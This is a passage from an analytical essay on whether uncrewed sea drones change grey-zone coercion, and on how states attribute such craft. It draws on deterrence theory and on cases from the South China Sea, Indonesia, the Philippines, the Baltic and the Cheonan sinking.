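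The paradox offers one explanation for coercion by crewed ships, so it can't by itself predict that drones will make coercion worse. But it does suggest that governments may feel free to wreck drones if they become confident that this will never lead to shooting between crewed ships. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Swarm at Sea* makes roughly this argument, saying that destroying a drone carries less political weight than attacking a ship, so "repeated engagements become routine rather than exceptional". The article describes the absence of a crew as lowering both the risk of escalation and the barrier to it. Both can be true if incidents become less dangerous but more common, in which case the total danger could rise or fall. The article's main evidence comes from the Black Sea and the Red Sea, where the attackers had already chosen to use deadly force. Ukraine's MAGURA V5 boats, at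 $250,000 to $300,000 each, destroyed eight Russian warships within a year of appearing, which is good evidence about the cost of naval war but weak evidence about whether a government at peace would start a confrontation.

Dan Altman's work is closer to what happens at reefs. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) argues that states seldom win territory by threatening others into giving it up. More often they use a fait accompli, taking a small piece and leaving the victim to accept the loss or reverse it by force. Altman counted more than a hundred such seizures since 1918, but little more than a dozen cases in which a public threat led a state to cede territory. *Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) adds speed to the definition, saying that a fait accompli transforms the situation before the other side can react. Ang gives China's island-building as an example of a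 series of faits accomplis.

Uncrewed craft look less useful than crewed ones for a fait accompli, which works because reversing it is dangerous. Much of that danger comes from the people on the spot. Unarmed drone boats would not have protected China's position at Scarborough Shoal in 2012 as the fishermen there did. Uncrewed craft could still support a seizure, for instance by scouting beforehand or obstructing ships sent to reverse it. An armed or booby-trapped craft would also be dangerous to remove, even with nobody aboard.

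Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) explains why a denial can be useful even when the other government knows it is false. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. The US government found out but kept quiet, because publicity would have brought demands to widen the war. Each government hid the fighting from the public, with the other's tacit help, and so kept it limited. Drones should make this easier because, as Lin-Greenberg points out, a government can more easily disavow a loss when nobody has died or been captured.

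Carson's mechanism works only if the target prefers to keep quiet. The Philippines has chosen publicity and films as much as it can, so collusion of this kind is unlikely at Scarborough. It is much more plausible underwater, where there are no journalists and a navy that finds a foreign vehicle may not want to reveal how it found it.

### A rule for the coercer

A simple decision rule can show how these considerations fit together. It is purely illustrative, with made-up numbers in arbitrary units. Suppose that a coercer acts if

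V > L + p × r × C

where V is what it gains, L is the expected loss of the craft and its crew, p is the chance that the target works out who did it, r is the chance that the target responds once it knows, and C is what that response would cost the coercer. The coercer pays C only if the target both identifies it and responds, so the rule multiplies the two chances. In every row below, V is 10 and C is 20.

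| Case | L | p | r | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed craft | 6 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 15.5 | Stay home |
| No crew, still easy to trace | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 10.5 | Stay home |
| Crewed, but harder to trace | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11 | Stay home |
| No crew and harder to trace | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | Act |
| Crewed, but the target seldom responds | 6 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 9.8 | Act |

With these numbers, removing the crew and halving the chance of attribution are together more than enough to change the decision, though neither is enough alone. Once L is down to 1, the coercer acts if the chance of attribution is below 0.9, compared with 0.4 when a crew is aboard, so a craft whose loss matters little to the coercer doesn't need to be very deniable.

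The last row describes a coercer that sends an ordinary crewed ship, even though it expects the target to identify it, because it doesn't expect much of a response. This row most resembles the South China Sea, where China's coast guard announces its own water-cannon attacks and the country's militia fleet reached a record size after researchers had exposed it. If low r explains most of the coercion so far, better attribution would do little to reduce it, and uncrewed craft would mostly make a tactic that already works cheaper.

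The rule also separates properties that people often confuse. Having no crew lowers L but not necessarily r, because the thesis that states retaliate less over drones (remote-controlled restraint) is about states that have lost their own drones. Deniability lowers p when the target is in doubt. In Carson's cases the target is in no doubt, so p stays high and the denial works by lowering r. The rule has no variable for software control, which might reduce L by making large numbers of craft affordable. Software control might also raise the chance of an accident that nobody ordered, which the rule leaves out.

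L may not be low either, since some uncrewed craft are expensive and capture can expose their technology. V may also fall along with L. If an uncrewed boat achieves only half as much as a coast guard cutter, V drops to 5, and even the cheap, deniable craft in the fourth row is no longer worth sending because its expected cost is 6.

The biggest simplification is treating r as a fixed number. The target chooses how often to respond, and it may hesitate when it isn't sure whom to blame. Formal models of deterrence with imperfect attribution cover this problem. Ang adds that coercers pick issues that matter less to the target than to themselves, which in effect means picking issues where r is low. But Baker warns that a confrontation might flare up unexpectedly if a coercer misjudges which tools an opponent is willing to use against fairly minor aggression.

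### What repetition does to a secret

Grey-zone coercion rarely consists of one act. If the target has a 0.5 chance of attributing each act, independently of the others, it has about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of attributing at least one act in a series of five. Even a much stealthier coercer, with a 0.1 chance of attribution per act, has a 41 per cent chance of exposure over five acts.

Real acts aren't independent, so exposure could come faster than the calculation suggests. Investigators who recover one boat will recognise the next, and a string of incidents that all benefit the same country is itself evidence. Exposure could also come more slowly, because a method that leaves no trace the first time may well leave none the fifth time.

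A campaign can still benefit the coercer even if it is exposed. Five acts by the cheap, deniable craft in the table would bring a gain of 50 for an expected cost of 30, even though the coercer would almost certainly be caught at least once. But if one attribution gives away all the later acts, p returns to 0.95 and the expected cost of each act rises to 10.5. That exceeds the gain of 10, so the coercer should stop. At even odds of discovery each time, the first attribution would come after two acts on average. A coercer that carries on openly after exposure, as China's militia did, was probably not relying on secrecy.

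### Watching as a deterrent

Targets of coercion can use drones too. Mahnken and colleagues, writing for a Washington defence think tank, propose that the United States and its allies keep large surveillance drones constantly in the air over six areas, including the South China Sea and the Baltic. They reason that an aggressor is less likely to act when it knows that it is being watched and that others can publish what they see. They want the aircraft to be easy to spot, because visibility is part of the deterrent. The drones need to detect only enough to make the aggressor doubt that it can finish before anyone reacts.

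Such drones would make a fait accompli harder by giving the defender earlier warning. A few extra days matter a great deal because American forces, unlike Chinese forces, have to cross an ocean to reach a disputed reef. Mahnken and colleagues also argue that interfering with the drones would itself be evidence of aggressive intent. They point to 1987, when the US Navy used surveillance footage to show that an Iranian vessel was laying mines in the Persian Gulf, and only then acted against it.

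They estimate that the plan would need 92 aircraft, half of them in the western Pacific, and would cost about $1.4 billion a year to operate, or around $15 million per aircraft. Existing budgets would cover this, because the plan reassigns drones that the United States and its allies already own or are buying. Even so, constant surveillance by drone is cheap only in comparison with crewed aircraft and satellites.

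Emily Harding's *Bad Idea: Deterrence by Detection* (2021), published by CSIS, objects that both the technical capability and a credible will to respond are missing. The second objection seems more serious in the South China Sea. Surveillance raises p in the decision rule, but p is already close to 1 when a white-hulled Chinese cutter uses a water cannon in front of journalists. In 2012 the Philippines spotted the Chinese boats at Scarborough and still lost control of the shoal. Surveillance should help more where p is low, such as around seabed cables or against unmarked boats. But the aircraft Mahnken and colleagues have in mind fly high over wide areas and would have trouble seeing anything underwater.

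### Can a cheap machine show resolve?

Besides avoiding consequences, a coercer usually wants to convince the target that resistance will be useless or painful. Cheap craft may be bad at this because the target may suspect a bluff. Every government wants its threats to be believed, including governments that would never carry them out, so a target learns nothing from a threat that a bluffer could make just as easily. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, describe two standard ways to make a threat credible. A state can sink costs, for example by paying for a mobilisation that a bluffer would not think worth the money, or it can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon.

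Troops stationed as a tripwire do some of both. During the Cold War the United States kept thousands of soldiers in Germany who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but whose deaths would have drawn America into the war. The troops aboard the BRP Sierra Madre at Second Thomas Shoal play a similar part. They could not hold off the Chinese navy, but China can't drag the ship away by force without a serious risk of killing Filipinos, which would cross Marcos's line. If Manila replaced the troops with cameras and sensors, it would avoid the dangerous supply runs, but China could then remove the ship without hurting anyone.

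The political scientist Amy Zegart thinks this tradition overrates cost. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014), she argues that an expensive deployment shows a state is willing to start a fight, but not that it is willing to keep fighting. Opponents know that voters tire of casualties. A state with armed drones can say "I can send drones at you, all day long" and be believed, because it loses so little by carrying on. Zegart later tested the idea in a survey of 259 foreign military officers taking courses at two American defence colleges between 2015 and 2017. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* reported the conclusion that costly threats may be less credible than scholars had assumed. The officers were giving opinions rather than making decisions in a crisis, and the survey asked about future armed drones resembling pilotless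 fighter jets, held by a state whose opponent had none.

Sterbenz and Trager accept this argument when the opponent is weaker, but not when the two sides are equals. In their model, a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds its cost of war. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, which makes fighting worth 7. If war would cost it 9, its threats are bluffs. If autonomous weapons cut that cost to 3, the threats become real, and a weaker opponent can see this without the state risking lives or money to prove it. An equal opponent that can still bombard the state's ports keeps the state's cost of war near 9, however cheap its boats are, so the state must again risk lives or money to be believed.

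Whether cheap craft can intimidate the Philippines may depend on whether China expects the United States to intervene. China is far stronger than the Philippines alone, so a threat made with cheap craft could be quite believable. It would be less believable if China expected to fight the United States as well, because drones do almost nothing to reduce the enormous damage of such a war.

Zegart's argument fits the grey zone in one respect, because a contest over a reef depends largely on who can keep going. The subsidised trawlers in the Spratlys already apply pressure by staying there. Replacing them with drones would make the pressure more credible only if the drones were as cheap to keep on station and as hard to push aside. Zegart's argument also concerns drones used to threaten lethal force, whereas a target can tolerate a solar-powered survey craft that turns up every day for a year,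 or buy some of its own.

Deniability makes coercion harder, because a target can't give in to a demand without knowing who is making it and what would end the pressure. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) reports Grieco and Hutto's finding that armed drones were good at raising terrorists' costs but poor at conveying clear threats, or assurances that the strikes would stop in return for compliance. The owner of those drones was well known, so an anonymous boat would presumably do worse. An untraceable craft can cut a cable or frighten a fishing fleet, and Baker lists the political unease that follows untraceable acts among the advantages a coercer might seek. But a coercer can't easily use such a craft to promise that the pressure will stop if the target leaves a reef. A coercer that wants obedience therefore has some reason to put its flag on the boat, although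 doing so gives up the deniability that made the boat attractive.

### Presence without a crew

Much of the work of navies and coast guards at disputed reefs is simply being there. The naval historian Richard Dunley has asked most directly whether uncrewed vessels can do this. In the Naval War College Review article *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?*, Dunley (2024) argues that operators and adversaries are still working out what an uncrewed vessel is and how to regard it, and that its differences from a crewed ship affect diplomacy, political signalling and escalation. An earlier article by Dunley concedes that autonomous systems can arguably perform military functions as well as crewed ships, with less risk and at lower cost. But Griffiths (2023) reports in *Uncrewed Systems and Naval Diplomacy* that Dunley does not think this is true of a navy's other work, such as diplomacy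 and policing.

In an interview with Laird (2023), published in *A Different Slant on Manned-Unmanned Teaming*, Dunley said that uncrewed craft can watch an area and deter by detection, but that a state needs to send a crewed ship to show it is ready to escalate further. This is partly because of symbolism. The name of the USS America alone sends a message when the ship sails into the South China Sea, and people react to a warship in a way that they don't react to a machine. On this view, a state would send a drone first, then a warship if the first message failed.

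Policing is also difficult without people. An uncrewed boat could manage the early steps of the drill that China's coast guard practised near Scarborough, such as voice warnings and water cannon, but today's craft can't put officers aboard a boat to inspect papers or arrest a fisherman. Those are the acts that most resemble governing a place. Dunley added in 360info that an opponent might board or seize an uncrewed vessel whose legal status was unclear, "easily precipitating a crisis". A state that sent a drone to avoid trouble could then have to decide how much it mattered to get the drone back.

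Advocates of using drones for freedom of navigation operations make the opposing case. In these operations, a navy sails through disputed water to show that it rejects another state's claim. An article in War on the Rocks argues that an uncrewed vessel can do this. A drone that crosses in a straight line without asking defies a coastal state's demand for advance permission for innocent passage, and no crew die if something goes wrong.

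The two positions are partly compatible. Sending a drone through disputed waters may be enough to put a legal objection on record, provided that other states accept it as a vessel with the right of passage. But the lack of risk to a crew, which makes the drone attractive, also makes it a weaker signal that a state would fight for that right. Coercing states also choose between crewed and crewless means. China has used buoys and floating barriers to mark its claim at Scarborough Shoal, but it keeps crewed cutters there to enforce it.

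### What would count against each theory

These theories make different predictions, and some of the differences should show up in incident records or experiments. The table applies each theory to uncrewed craft at sea, in several cases taking it further than its author did.

| Theory | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs (Jervis, Van Evera) | States coerce more often once they have uncrewed craft | Uncrewed craft replace crewed patrols, and the number of incidents stays flat |
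| Added low rungs (from Kahn) | More confrontations stop at a stage that involves only machines | States send drones first and crewed ships just as often as before |
| Thresholds (Schelling) | Responses jump when someone dies, and depend little on the price of a lost craft | States respond to an expensive drone's loss as strongly as to a death |
| Threats that leave something to chance (Schelling) | Crewed ships give way less to a drone they think harmless than to a crewed ship | They give way equally often to both |
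| Stability–instability (from Snyder) | Clashes between drones multiply but stay separate from clashes between crews | Drone clashes regularly lead to clashes between crewed ships |
| Fait accompli (from Altman) | Targets remove unarmed uncrewed outposts more readily than crewed ones | Uncrewed outposts last just as long |
| Shared secrecy (Carson) | A government that knows the culprit responds more mildly if the public doesn't | Publicity makes no difference to the response |
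| Deterrence by detection (Mahnken and colleagues) | Coercers try fewer surprise moves where drones keep constant watch | Attempts continue at the same rate under observation |
| Cheap persistence (Zegart) | Targets yield to long-running drone pressure at least as often as to costly deployments | Targets wait the drones out and yield only to crewed forces |
| Crewed presence (Dunley) | Rivals read a crewed ship as a stronger commitment than a drone on the same mission | Rivals read the two in the same way |

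Incident records alone are unlikely to settle most of these questions. Governments may send drones where they would not risk a crew or where they care less about the outcome, so a mild reaction to a lost drone could reflect the low stakes as much as the absence of a crew. Records also miss the acts that nobody detected and the ones that both sides kept quiet, which matter most for Carson's theory. An experiment can hold the stakes constant and change only whether a crew was aboard, but participants know that the crisis is invented and that no one will blame them for the result.

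## How do states work out who is behind an uncrewed craft?

To attribute an uncrewed craft, investigators have to establish five things: what the object is, who built it, where it entered the water, who was operating it, and whether a government ordered or tolerated the operation. Each judgement depends on the earlier ones, so doubts compound. An investigator who is 90 per cent sure of every step, given the steps before it, should be only 59 per cent sure of the whole chain (0.9⁵). In real cases, confidence varies more between steps. Investigators can often identify the object and its maker within days, but they may never identify the operator.

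| Link | Useful evidence | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Wreckage, photographs, sonar recordings | Small, quiet craft often pass unnoticed |
| Maker | Labels, serial numbers, electronics, sales brochures | Commercial parts point to a supplier with many customers |
| Launch point | Position logs, marine growth on the hull, ship-tracking data, satellite images | A craft with no crew needs no port and no large mother ship |
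| Operator | Radio links, SIM cards, satellite-modem accounts, mission files | There is nobody to question, and an autonomous craft may transmit very little |
| Government | Intercepted orders, payments, informants, patterns across incidents | No captured sailor can name a superior, and a private operator adds another layer |

A glider's launch point can be hard to trace. At one kilometre an hour, a glider can travel 720 kilometres in a month, so a navy that finds one after a month at sea would have to consider about 1.6 million square kilometres of possible launch points, before allowing for currents. Ship-tracking data can show which research vessels crossed that area, but the naval analyst H I Sutton points out in RUSI's *Underwater Drone Incidents Point to China’s Expanding Intelligence Gathering* that even a rubber dinghy can launch a small glider.

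Autonomy has a more mixed effect on attribution. *MAV-ISR* (Chen, 2025), a law article about surveillance by autonomous craft, argues that autonomy may stop a coastal state from proving which country was responsible. That is plausible while the craft is at sea, because it needs no instructions from shore that a listening station could intercept. But if the craft is captured, autonomy can reveal more, because the craft has to carry its instructions, including its route and perhaps a recovery point. A remotely operated boat can leave most of that information on a computer ashore.

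Investigators can also learn things from a captured craft that a crew would conceal. Detained sailors can refuse to answer, agree on a story or ask for their consul, but a memory chip may hold every position since launch, and a satellite modem has an identity number that the network company can match to a paying customer, if it cooperates. Owners can make tracing harder by encrypting the data or filing the markings off the chips. Many craft also never reach investigators because, as Savitz notes, recovery is almost impossible in some waters.

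### Gliders and a mooring in Indonesia

Fishermen rather than navies have made most of the known finds in South-East Asia, so nobody knows how many craft have passed through unseen. RUSI lists five finds of the Sea Wing, a Chinese research glider, between 2016 and 2020, one in Vietnam and four in Indonesia. A Sea Wing found in the Riau Islands in March 2019 was still marked in Chinese with its name and that of the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These markings established only the first two links of the chain.

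The best-documented find came on 20 December 2020, when fishermen near Selayar Island, south of Sulawesi, caught a glider just over two metres long. According to Radio Free Asia's *Indonesian Navy Probes 'Sea Glider' Drone Found in National Waters*, the navy's chief of staff, Yudo Margono, told reporters that it had no marking to show its origin, and gave the navy's hydrographic centre a month to find out where it came from. Sutton identified it as a Sea Wing from photographs alone, because the model has a distinctive shape. Its parts are less distinctive, and the external sensor for salinity, temperature and depth looks identical to one from a leading American manufacturer.

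The provincial governor thought the Selayar glider was probably Chinese-made but said that nobody knew who had put it there, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesian governor says ‘seaglider’ drone that caused security scare was made in China*. Recorded Future, a security company, suggested that the Chinese survey vessel Xiang Yang Hong 06 might have launched it. The ship had released twelve Sea Wings in the Indian Ocean a year earlier. It left Qingdao on 11 December and switched off its tracking signal on 18 December, north of the Sulu Sea in the Philippines. But Selayar is roughly 2,000 kilometres further south, and fishermen found the glider there two days later. The ship could hardly have covered that distance in time, especially as the glider also needed time to drift into a net. It might have released the glider on an earlier voyage, but several other ships might also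 have released it.

The glider's colour is also ambiguous evidence. The Maritime Executive's *Fisherman Catches Underwater Drone With Chinese Characteristics* noted that the glider was mostly black, while almost all civilian vehicles are brightly coloured so that their owners can find them. The black finish could mean that the user was military or that the yellow paint had worn off. If the paint had worn off, the glider had been in the water for a long time, and the December voyage matters even less.

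Sutton infers from the operator's behaviour, rather than from the hardware, that no one had authorised the survey. All four Indonesian finds were in territorial waters, where a foreign survey needs permission. Owners of lost gliders normally want them back, or at least the data, yet nobody seems to have claimed this one. The inference seems right, but it doesn't show that the operator meant the glider to be there. An institute whose glider had accidentally drifted across a boundary would also have reasons to keep quiet.

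In early April 2026 a fisherman north of Lombok hauled in an object 3.7 metres long and about 70 centimetres across. He found it close to the Lombok Strait, one of the few passages between the Pacific and Indian Oceans deep enough for submarines to pass through submerged. The Star's *Indonesian fisherman nets surprise catch* (2026) reported that it had the logo of the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation, a state-owned builder of submarines and surveillance equipment, and a partly hidden reference to a research institute. Police checked it for explosives and radioactive material, found no immediate threat and arranged to hand it to the navy.

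News reports may have been wrong to call the object an underwater drone. Sutton, in comments to Australia's ABC relayed by Lokmat Times, described a sensor system that is anchored to the seabed and sends up a buoy to transmit its data. If the object was such a system, it had no route to reconstruct. Either someone had chosen that spot near the strait, or the system had broken loose from a mooring elsewhere. China's foreign ministry said it had no specific details and that research equipment often drifts into other countries' waters after malfunctions. That excuse is hard to disprove without the equipment's own records.

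The logo doesn't identify the operator either. Lowy Institute's *No flag, no crew, no rights* reports that the object contained an acoustic Doppler current profiler, which uses sound to measure current speed at different depths. Scientists, oil companies and submariners all want that information, and a state-owned manufacturer can sell to any of them. Indonesia's navy had not confirmed an owner a day or so after the find, according to RRI's *Indonesian Navy Investigates Underwater Object Found in Gili Trawangan* (2026). The Star's *Indonesia probes torpedo-like object found in its waters* (2026) reported that two days later the navy was still promising an in-depth examination to determine the origin. Its public position was much the same as after the Selayar find, although this time the maker's logo was on the hull.

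### Five vehicles in the Philippines

The Philippines went further, and in April 2025 its navy published results for three of five underwater vehicles recovered there between July 2022 and December 2024. People had found the five at sites from Ilocos Norte in the far north to Misamis Oriental on the southern island of Mindanao. Several of the sites are well inside the archipelago, far from the disputed reefs. Of the other two vehicles, the one from Zambales was too badly damaged for the navy to recover any data, and the navy was still studying the one from Masbate.

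Nepomuceno (2025), in *Drones found in PH waters 2022-2024 possibly from China*, lists what the examiners found:

- sensors for salinity, temperature and depth in all three vehicles
- chips from which somebody had removed the markings
- a transceiver for the Iridium satellite network, marked HWA Create, the name of a Beijing company that serves defence and civilian customers
- a China Telecom SIM card
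- a battery pack marked "China Electronics Technology Corps"

The stored data covered water depth, salinity, temperature and how sound travels underwater. Corrales (2025) reports in *Tests show underwater drones found in PH likely from China* that the United States helped with the forensics and that the SIM card had made its last contact in mainland China.

Philippine officials described these results with different degrees of confidence. Jonathan Malaya of the National Security Council said the examination had "conclusively" shown that the drones were of Chinese origin. The navy's spokesman, Roy Vincent Trinidad, gave a "55 to 80 percent likelihood" that the Chinese Communist Party had deployed them, and explained that some components had no Chinese markings and were commercially available. The two statements are compatible because Malaya used "conclusively" for the drones' origin, but said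 only "in all likelihood" about their deployment.

Trinidad's range may simply have been a way of saying that China was the likely operator, and it probably isn't a measurement. American intelligence agencies have a standard table that turns words into percentages, and in it "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent.

The SIM card is good evidence that somebody had switched the vehicle on in China. It is weak evidence of who put the vehicle into Philippine waters, because a mobile phone card works only within range of a mast and could have connected during a factory test and never again. The missing chip markings are more suggestive, since a university has little reason to remove them, though Trinidad acknowledged that they may have been removed to prevent copying. Identifying a customer through the Iridium account would be most useful, but nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether investigators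 did so.

The fifth vehicle shows how slow the work can be. Fishermen found it off Masbate on 30 December 2024. It was bright yellow, about 3.5 metres long and marked HY-119. A week later the navy expected to need six to eight weeks to examine its structure, electronics, power source and any stored data, according to Manila Bulletin's *Analysis of submersible drone found off Masbate’s coast to take up to two months* (2025). Manila Bulletin's *Submersible drone found off Masbate’s coast Chinese-made* reported that police had told senators the vehicle was Chinese-made, but the navy had not finished its examination by mid-April, fifteen weeks after the find. The public had waited almost three years for findings on the vehicle from July 2022. Malaya responded to the findings by calling for more patrols and asking people to report anything suspicious.

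### When the operator is a company

On 16 June 2026 the Californian company Seasats sailed one of its Lightfish boats close to a Chinese guided-missile destroyer about 105 kilometres north-west of Luzon, inside the Philippine exclusive economic zone, and filmed the ship. A Lightfish costs about $240,000. One or two people can launch it from a boat ramp, and it can stay at sea for up to six months. Seasats gave the video to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026).

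Reuters identified the ship as a Type 052D destroyer by comparing its deck, superstructure, crane and mast with archive pictures, a check that anybody with the video could repeat. The position came from Seasats' own data and the date from the file's metadata, both records that the operator controlled. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but if a state accused a company of trespassing and the company denied it, they would have to argue over this kind of record.

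Seasats, the operator, identified itself because the footage was good advertising. If it had stayed silent, China could have recovered the boat, traced it to Seasats and still not known whether anyone in the US government had asked for the trip. Seasats has won more than $100 million in US government contracts, and its boats have carried equipment for signals intelligence and electronic warfare. A Chinese official could reasonably see the company as an arm of the American state, much as American officials see Chinese survey companies, but the contracts do not prove that the government directed this trip. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unfamiliar with the situation. The Philippine embassy reminded "all parties" not to escalate tensions, which could have applied to the destroyer, the drone or both.

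Chen expects such cases to become more common, because states and companies can share a craft through joint ventures, technical support, subscriptions or donations. Australia's Ghost Shark, a large underwater vehicle, is a joint project of the defence department and the Australian arm of the American company Anduril, but nobody would doubt whose navy had sent one. Doubt is more likely with a subscription, where a company owns and runs the boat and a government buys only the data.

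### Known ships and unknown intentions in the Baltic

Crewed ships have caused most of the recent damage to cables and pipelines in the Baltic. Investigators have usually identified the ship quickly, but they have had far less success in showing that the damage was intentional.

The Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia ruptured in October 2023. Finnish investigators found a drag trail on the seabed and a large broken anchor beside the pipe, and tracking data showed that the Hong Kong-flagged container ship Newnew Polar Bear was above the pipeline when the damage occurred. China later accepted that the ship had caused the damage but blamed a storm. In May 2025, Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain with criminal damage, a charge that does not address the Chinese government's conduct.

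The Chinese bulk carrier Yi Peng 3 passed over two telecom cables as they failed in November 2024. A month later, China let Swedish, German, Finnish and Danish representatives aboard for an inspection run by Chinese officials. Sweden's accident investigation authority reported in April 2025 that it could not tell whether the crew had dropped the anchor on purpose or failed to secure it. Another ship, the Vezhen, damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia in January 2025. A Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage after about a week and blamed bad weather, poor equipment and poor seamanship.

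Finland could not prove intent in the Eagle S case, although it held the tanker and its crew. The Helsinki district court said any negligence was a matter for the ship's flag state or the sailors' home countries, because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters. Prosecutors said they would appeal.

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Autonomous Ghosts are Reshaping Irregular Warfare and Maritime Security* argues that a well-run operation with uncrewed craft could make it impossible to identify the culprit, though it concedes that robots are far from replacing divers and dragging anchors. An underwater vehicle does hide the culprit better, because it broadcasts no position and leaves no anchor behind, but it also makes the intent more obvious. Anchors suit deniable attacks because ships do drop them by mistake. There is no innocent reason for a robot with a cutting tool to be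 at a cable, and a clean cut would rule out the defence that worked for the Eagle S crew.

The Nord Stream explosions of September 2022 fit this pattern, although people rather than robots seem to have planted the charges. Everyone agrees that the explosives were placed on the three gas pipelines deliberately, so the dispute is about who was responsible. Sweden and Denmark closed their inquiries in February 2024 without charging anyone. German investigators found traces of explosive on a rented yacht, the Andromeda, and traced its crew to Ukraine, whose government denies involvement. In October 2025 a Polish court refused to hand over one suspect. The following month Italy extradited another to Germany, Serhii Kuznietsov, who has denied taking part. More than three years after the explosions, Germany had a suspect in custody but no verdict on who carried out the attack or who ordered it.

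### When several states could have done it

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this problem mathematically. They had cyberattacks in mind but note that the model also applies to conventional attacks whose origin is unclear. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, determined by chance, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender doesn't see what happened and must decide whom to punish, if anyone, based on a signal that represents all its evidence. The signal can be wrong in three ways: it can indicate an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real attack (a detection failure) or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification).

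The defender gains something by punishing the right state and loses more by punishing an innocent one. It therefore punishes a suspect only when it is sure enough. Leaving false alarms aside, and assuming that each state is equally likely to get an opportunity, its belief that state i is guilty is

aᵢqᵢ / (a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + …)

where a is how often a state attacks when it can, and q is the chance that its attack would produce the evidence at hand. Suppose two states would leave identical evidence and each attacks in 20 per cent of its opportunities. After an attack, each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If one of them starts attacking 60 per cent of the time, the other's share of suspicion falls to 25 per cent, though it has changed nothing. It now risks less by attacking, so it attacks more.

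One aggressive state emboldens others because it draws suspicion for their attacks. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed a cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, which worked as a disguise because North Korea was already a prime suspect. Similarly, after so many finds of Chinese gliders, another country that wanted to survey Indonesian waters might use Chinese parts to disguise its craft. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers prefer to mimic a state that is aggressive and whose attacks are easy to recognise. In an interview with MIT News, Wolitzky warned that always retaliating against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

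Better detection can weaken deterrence, which is the model's most surprising result. In one example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of all attacks. When it notices an Israeli attack, the evidence is always of one kind, which we can call red. When it notices a Saudi attack, the evidence is equally likely to be red or blue. Blue evidence therefore proves Saudi guilt, while red evidence makes Israel 76 per cent likely to be guilty. Iran retaliates in both cases, which limits Israel to attacking in 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia to 50 per cent.

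Now Iran buys sensors that catch the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these newly detected attacks look blue. At the old rates of attack, blue evidence would mean only a 38 per cent chance that Saudi Arabia was guilty, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia then begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look red, which lowers the chance that Israel is responsible for red evidence to 62 per cent. Iran therefore stops retaliating after red evidence too, and punishes no attacks at all even though it detects more than before.

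Better evidence can also lead to more attacks when there is only one suspect. Suppose a navy learns that some of a rival's gliders contain a unique modem. Finding the modem proves the rival's guilt, but a glider without one now seems less likely to be the rival's, so the navy hesitates in cases where it would once have acted. In the paper's numerical example, a decisive clue turns up in a quarter of attacks, and the rate of attack rises from one in four opportunities to one in three.

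Other improvements always strengthen deterrence. The defender can reduce false alarms, detect more attacks without getting worse at telling attackers apart, or detect additional attacks that it can attribute to the right state. This suggests that seabed sensors that register only that something went past are a doubtful purchase for a coastal state. A catalogue of hull shapes, propeller noises and modem types should be worth more, because it helps with identification.

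The model fits the South China Sea poorly. Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knew the culprit would want to retaliate, and they explicitly set aside the older question of whether a threat to retaliate is credible. Manila usually knows the culprit there but still only protests, and there are few plausible suspects other than China. The model fits the Baltic better, where a broken cable could be the work of Russia, someone acting for Russia, or a careless crew.

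### Knowing and saying

The sinking of the South Korean corvette Cheonan shows the uses and limits of a technical inquiry. The ship broke in two near the disputed sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. South Korea raised the wreck and set up an inquiry with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. The investigators concluded from the bent hull and torn steel that a torpedo with about 250 kilograms of explosive had exploded beneath the ship without touching it. In May a trawler dredging the site brought up a torpedo's propellers and motor. The parts matched drawings in a brochure that North Korea had used to sell torpedoes abroad, and one had "No. 1" written on it in Korean.

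The brochure identified the torpedo's maker, but the torpedo was offered for export, so someone else could have fired it. Nobody had tracked the attacking submarine. To identify the operator, the inquiry relied on intelligence that a few small North Korean submarines had left their base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it, while the submarines of other neighbouring countries had stayed in or near port.

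Very few attacks at sea will be investigated more thoroughly than this one, but the findings did not end the political dispute over who was responsible. North Korea denied any involvement. Russia sent its own experts and never published their findings, and China declined to blame its ally. In July 2010 the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out, and noted North Korea's denial. A Seoul National University survey that year found that only about a third of South Koreans trusted the official conclusion. Seoul cut most trade with the North but did not strike back. The evidence convinced Seoul and its allies, but more forensic evidence would not have persuaded governments that had reasons not to agree.

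A government can also be privately certain who sent a craft, from evidence it will never publish. Reporting on submarine movements reveals something about who was watching, and a recording from a seabed sensor reveals where the sensor is and what it can detect. The owner of a stealthy craft would gladly lose one vehicle to learn this. A coastal state may therefore prefer to let fishermen take the credit for finding a craft.

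Governments also stay silent because they fear being wrong. In 1998 the Pentagon first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its computers and, according to Baliga and colleagues, even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Another reason is that naming a culprit puts pressure on a government to respond, which is unwelcome if it trades heavily with the culprit or doubts it would win a confrontation.

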